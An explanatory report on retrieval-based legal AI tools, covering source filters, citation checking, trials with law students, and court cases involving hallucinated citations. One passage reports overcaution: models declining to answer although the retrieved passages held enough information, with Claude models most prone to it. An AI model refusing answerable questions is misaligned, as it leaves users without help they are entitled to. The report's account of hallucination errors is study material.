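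A system could filter cases by jurisdiction and status, excluding overruled decisions and those from courts whose rulings do not bind the user. This would address some of the errors in commercial tools, but measurements of its effect on the accuracy of legal answers are hard to find. Zhao and colleagues largely left the age and authority of decisions out of their evaluation, so their scores could not reflect the benefit of this filter.

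Filters also need care because the newest source is not always the right one. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (Ishihara, Keyaki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Japanese medical lawsuits. A court judges whether a doctor was negligent by the medical knowledge at the time of treatment, but it decides whether the treatment caused the harm by the latest knowledge available when the hearings close. The researchers propose attaching dates of validity to each source and choosing sources separately for each issue, but they have not yet tested the idea.

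A strict jurisdiction filter can also leave too little law to answer the question. Only four or five documents in the Canadian collection, about 0.4%, came from Yukon. A system restricted to them would not have mistaken a British Columbia case for a Yukon one, but it might have found nothing useful. The filter would need to let through Supreme Court of Canada decisions, as well as cases from other provinces if they were clearly labelled.

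**Permission to abstain.** The four models in the Victorian experiment could decline to answer, and they correctly did so 74% to 95% of the time when the right passage was missing. But they left 19% of the questions without a usable answer when they had only the right passage. Franzone and colleagues did not repeat the test without the option to decline, so how much it helps is unknown. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a general test in Japanese and English, also found that models sometimes decline when the passages contain enough information, and that Claude models had the strongest tendency to do so.

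Training might teach models to decline to answer when they should. Franzone and colleagues trained small models to choose the better of two answers to a legal question, given the retrieved passages, so that these models could help train others. The training worked poorly at first, partly because refusals averaged about 11 tokens and unsupported answers about 100, so length could obscure the differences that mattered. After the researchers rewrote the examples to similar lengths and added general ones, one model, Ministral 8B, improved from 59% to 85% accuracy. They have not yet tested whether models trained this way write better legal answers.

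A system can require a source for every claim and check that the source supports it. *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (2026) describes a tax system that does this and can also decline to answer, which it did most often when the documents matched the question poorly. As with filters, measurements of legal answers before and after adding these checks are hard to find.

The closest evidence comes from the test on legal briefs in which GPT-5 missed about one in six misrepresented holdings. A check that accurate would remove many false statements if it compared each claim with the text of the source. A check that only confirmed that the source exists would have passed the Canadian answer about solicitor-client privilege.

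## Do people make fewer legal errors when their AI tool retrieves sources?

The quality of legal work depends on both the AI tool and how carefully its user checks the output. In the first randomised trial to compare AI tools with and without retrieval, law students submitted less invented material when they used the tool with retrieval. But they submitted about as little invented material with that tool as they did with no AI at all, and retrieval hardly improved the overall accuracy of their work.

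### A trial with law students

In an earlier trial, reported in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave some law students access to GPT-4 for realistic tasks. Those students worked much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues then tested two newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025). Vincent AI, from the legal publisher vLex, searches legal sources before it answers. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, works through a problem in steps before answering, but it had no legal database to search.

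The participants were 127 law students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan, all past their first year. In October 2024, they completed six assignments typical of a junior lawyer's work: a client email, a memo for a partner, a non-disclosure agreement, a motion to consolidate, an analysis of a complaint, and a persuasive letter about a non-compete clause. Each student used Vincent for two assignments, o1-preview for two and no AI for two, chosen at random.

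The trial's entry in a public registry, Barry and colleagues' *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), gives the grading plan. Law professors scored accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism from 1 to 7, and the overall quality score was the average of the five. The students reported their own working times. The researchers filed the entry in December 2024, more than six weeks after the trial ended, so it isn't evidence that they chose these measures before seeing any results.

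The table combines figures from the paper's abstract, LawNext (2025) and Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. The gains are relative to work without AI.

| Result | No AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations found | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| Gain in quality, on four of the six assignments | – | 8–15% | 10–28% |
| Time saved, on five assignments | – | 14–37% | 12–28% |
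| Gain in productivity, on five assignments | – | 38–115% | 34–140% |

Productivity is quality divided by minutes worked. The highest figures look surprising, because even Vincent's largest gain in quality combined with its largest saving in time would raise productivity by only 83% (1.15 / 0.63 = 1.83), not 115%. The researchers may have averaged each student's own ratio, in which case a few students who reported very short times could have raised the figure. Schwarcz later gave a range of 50% to 130% in *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* (Insurance Thought Leadership, 2026).

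**Invented material.** Each column covers about 254 assignments (two for each of 127 students), so hallucinations were rare with or without AI. If both tools were equally likely to cause hallucinations, and each hallucination were independent, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur about 6% of the time. The trial is therefore moderate evidence that students submit less invented material with Vincent than with o1-preview. Students submitted only one fewer hallucination with Vincent than without AI, which is no evidence that Vincent reduces invented material compared with unaided work, although vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) advertised "even fewer than humans".

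Vincent did not raise accuracy scores much on any assignment, and it lowered them on one, according to Law360. o1-preview improved accuracy only on the analysis of a complaint, for which the students already had the document they needed. Only about 42 students used each tool on each assignment, so the trial could have been too small to detect a modest improvement.

Both tools improved clarity, organisation and professionalism. When the researchers reread the work knowing who had used AI, they found the AI-assisted writing more polished and largely free of typos. This helps the reader, but it may remove a warning sign for a supervisor who checks the law when the writing is careless.

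### The tools differed in more than retrieval

Vincent ran on GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, and supplied prompts suited to the user's task and documents. Students using o1-preview, a reasoning model, had to write their own prompts. The gap in hallucinations could therefore come from the model, the prompts or retrieval. OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 produced more false references than the other models in the Japanese bar exam study, so o1-preview may have been unusually likely to invent material. To isolate the effect of retrieval, the researchers would have needed another group using GPT-4o with the same prompts as Vincent but no search.

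o1-preview brought the larger gains in quality and improved the legal analysis itself on three assignments. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, and newer products do so. The trial can't show how much retrieval adds to a strong reasoning model.

In a follow-up trial, about 100 law students had up to 75 minutes to write a memo explaining a legal rule, using five relevant sources supplied at the start. Schwarcz and three colleagues released the study in April 2026, and Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes it. Students using Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote better memos and finished faster than those working without AI. They also did better when all the students later applied the rule to new facts without AI.

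Afterwards, all the students had 20 minutes to revise their second memo with Gemini, and many of the memos got slightly worse. The researchers advise against using AI under artificially tight deadlines or when tired. This trial didn't test retrieval either, but it suggests that good sources help most when people have time to work with them.

### Do people open the sources?

Retrieval changes how a user must check an answer. If a tool presents the dissent in *Ortiz v. Bell* as the law, its link still leads to a real case on the right subject, so the Westmark tenant's lawyer has to read the decision to discover the error.

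Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, describes a court filing that cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a real decision, for the statement that a lawyer's duty to supervise "is nondelegable". The citation was correct and the idea fits the general principles that the *Zubulake* decisions discuss, but the quotation appears nowhere in the opinion. A lawyer who knew the subject might have found the quotation believable.

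Citations can also make people trust an answer without reading the sources. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people recruited online each asked a chatbot ten questions of their choice and rated its answers. Some saw no citations, while others saw one or five. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random ones from other people's questions. They trusted answers less with random links than with relevant ones, and no more with five links than with one.

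Participants checked a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that included citations, or about 10%. Ding and colleagues tracked checking by mouse movement, and pointing at a citation displayed its web address, so some participants counted as checking may never have opened the source. Participants who checked trusted the answers less, but they may have checked because they already had doubts.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI Systems*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) found similar behaviour among 12 undergraduates who used nine chatbots. The students had to judge whether each answer was accurate, but nobody told them to look at the references. On every system, they pointed at or clicked on references less than 25% of the time. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for pointing and 12% for clicking.

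Lawyers have far more reason than study participants answering trivia questions to check AI output, but the evidence about them comes mostly from surveys. In a survey of more than 250 legal professionals by the recruitment firm Paragon Legal, 67% said they had needed to override or correct AI output (Legal Cheek, 2026). Many lawyers therefore catch some errors, but the survey doesn't measure how many they miss.

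John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, asked 380 Indian law students how often they checked AI-generated citations against a reliable database. About 71% of the students had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times averaged 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. The researchers suggest that students start checking after a bad experience, but it could also be that students who check more find more fabrications.

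Warnings may help, but perhaps only with the specific problem they describe. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a Boston University experiment in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths. The warned students checked its summaries more often, but not its maths. Some said they checked less because of the time limit.

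### How often do checkers catch the error?

Researchers do not seem to have published a test in which they gave lawyers a retrieval tool's answers containing known misgrounded citations and counted how many the lawyers caught. One person's experience suggests that checking is slow. A marker of law students' assignments wrote in the Australian magazine LSJ that they at first overlooked several plausible inaccuracies and found them only after spending several hours on each assignment. The marker calls the gradual slide into accepting AI text without thorough checks "verification drift".

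People seem to do better when told exactly what to check. Verma asked three legal analysts whether citations supported the statements they accompanied, after altering some of the citations to point to the wrong case or page. The analysts' answers matched the expected ones 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for legal briefs. Each set had only 23 citations, and a busy lawyer would not normally concentrate on one citation at a time.

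Software could do some of the citation checking. Verma gave 14 model configurations a passage and the text of the source it cited, and asked whether the source supported the passage. The models caught 93% to 100% of the citations that pointed to an unrelated case. When the case was right but the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. They often accepted a wrong page because it was about the right topic.

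False alarms reduce the time that software saves. On briefs, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning caught 82% of the wrong pages but also flagged 14.4% of the valid citations. At those rates, if a brief had 100 citations and five pointed to the wrong page, the model would flag about 18 citations, only four of them wrong, and miss one error. The lawyer would have far fewer citations to read but could not assume that the rest were correct.

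Liu and colleagues gave models a harder task, since the models had to find the sources themselves. They planted errors in half of 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and added 300 holdings written by language models. GPT-5 found 58% of the errors in the test portion without search tools and 84% with them, but only 41% of the passages it then flagged were wrong. Claude Opus 4.8, working in Anthropic's coding agent, found only 63% of the errors, but 76% of the passages it flagged were wrong.

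Real filings probably contain fewer errors than these excerpts, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags. The planted errors may also differ from those that AI tools make. But the models also found more than ten citation mistakes that the original human authors had made.

Limited access to case law also makes citations harder to check. GPT-5 caught only 53% of the wrong page numbers, partly because free copies of US decisions often lack the official page numbers. Free databases also omit some cases. Of 132 correct citations missing from CourtListener's lookup, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% and GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25%. People without a lawyer face the same difficulty because they rarely subscribe to Westlaw or Lexis. Canada has a free national database, and a tribunal there remarked that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

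Neither paper tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may check citations better.

### What courts have found

Courts see the errors that no one caught before filing. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, one of the lawyers testified that he had not realised ChatGPT could invent cases. The court still found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith, because they had consciously avoided the truth and made misleading statements to the court, and it imposed a $5,000 penalty. ChatGPT had answered without searching a legal database, so the case does not show whether retrieval reduces errors.

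Some lawyers have since blamed retrieval-based tools for errors or said they used them. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, the Thomson Reuters assistant, to prepare a brief. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that his briefs cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. It also found that he had wrongly left staff to supervise the AI-generated work, according to the extracts in LLRX.

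UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites *Farris* as an example of a retrieval system that hallucinated. The court attributed the false quotations to AI output that the lawyer had failed to verify. But it was ruling on his professional duties and did not test CoCounsel, so the decision doesn't establish how the tool went wrong or how often it makes such errors.

*Fletcher v. Experian*, from February 2026, provides weaker evidence against particular tools. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, the lawyer named Casetext and vLex among her sources. The Fifth Circuit did not determine which source had produced the errors. It fined her $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming, so her account of the tools may be unreliable.

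Removing a fake citation does not necessarily correct a legal filing. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon federal court described deleting the invented cases while keeping the statements of law they had supported as a cover-up rather than a correction.

### Why the court cases do not give an error rate

The largest collection of such cases is Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It listed 2,184 cases worldwide on 10 October 2026, up from 1,352 in April. The United States accounted for 1,492 of the October total. The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Some entries record only a warning.

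Among US entries that involve lawyers, Vaquill counted four from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to mid-October. More US entries involve people representing themselves (885) than lawyers (587).

These numbers do not show that the tools are getting worse. The number of entries depends on three things:

Entries = filings prepared with AI × share containing false material × share of those that a court notices and discusses

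Only the number of entries is known. If lawyers prepared 100,000 filings with AI, 2% contained false material, and courts noticed a tenth of those, the database would gain 200 entries. It would also gain 200 if lawyers prepared 20,000 filings, 10% contained false material, and courts again noticed a tenth. More use of AI and more alert judges would both raise the total, even if the tools became more accurate.

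The last share probably also differs by type of error, because invented cases are easier to notice than misrepresented ones. When retrieval tools err, they tend to misrepresent real cases, so the database probably misses a larger share of their errors than of ChatGPT's invented cases.

The database can't be used to rank the tools either, because nobody has published how many filings lawyers prepared with each. Only 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers name a tool. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. If the counts were 57 and 35, and lawyers had prepared 1.6 times as many filings with GPT models as with legal products, both groups would have the same rate of entries per filing. A lawyer in trouble may also prefer to name a respected legal product.

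The missing rates would have to come from controlled studies, but *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that there are too few for a lawyer to judge how a tool will perform on a particular matter. The existing studies measure different tasks, and each covers particular tools at one point in time, while the products keep changing.
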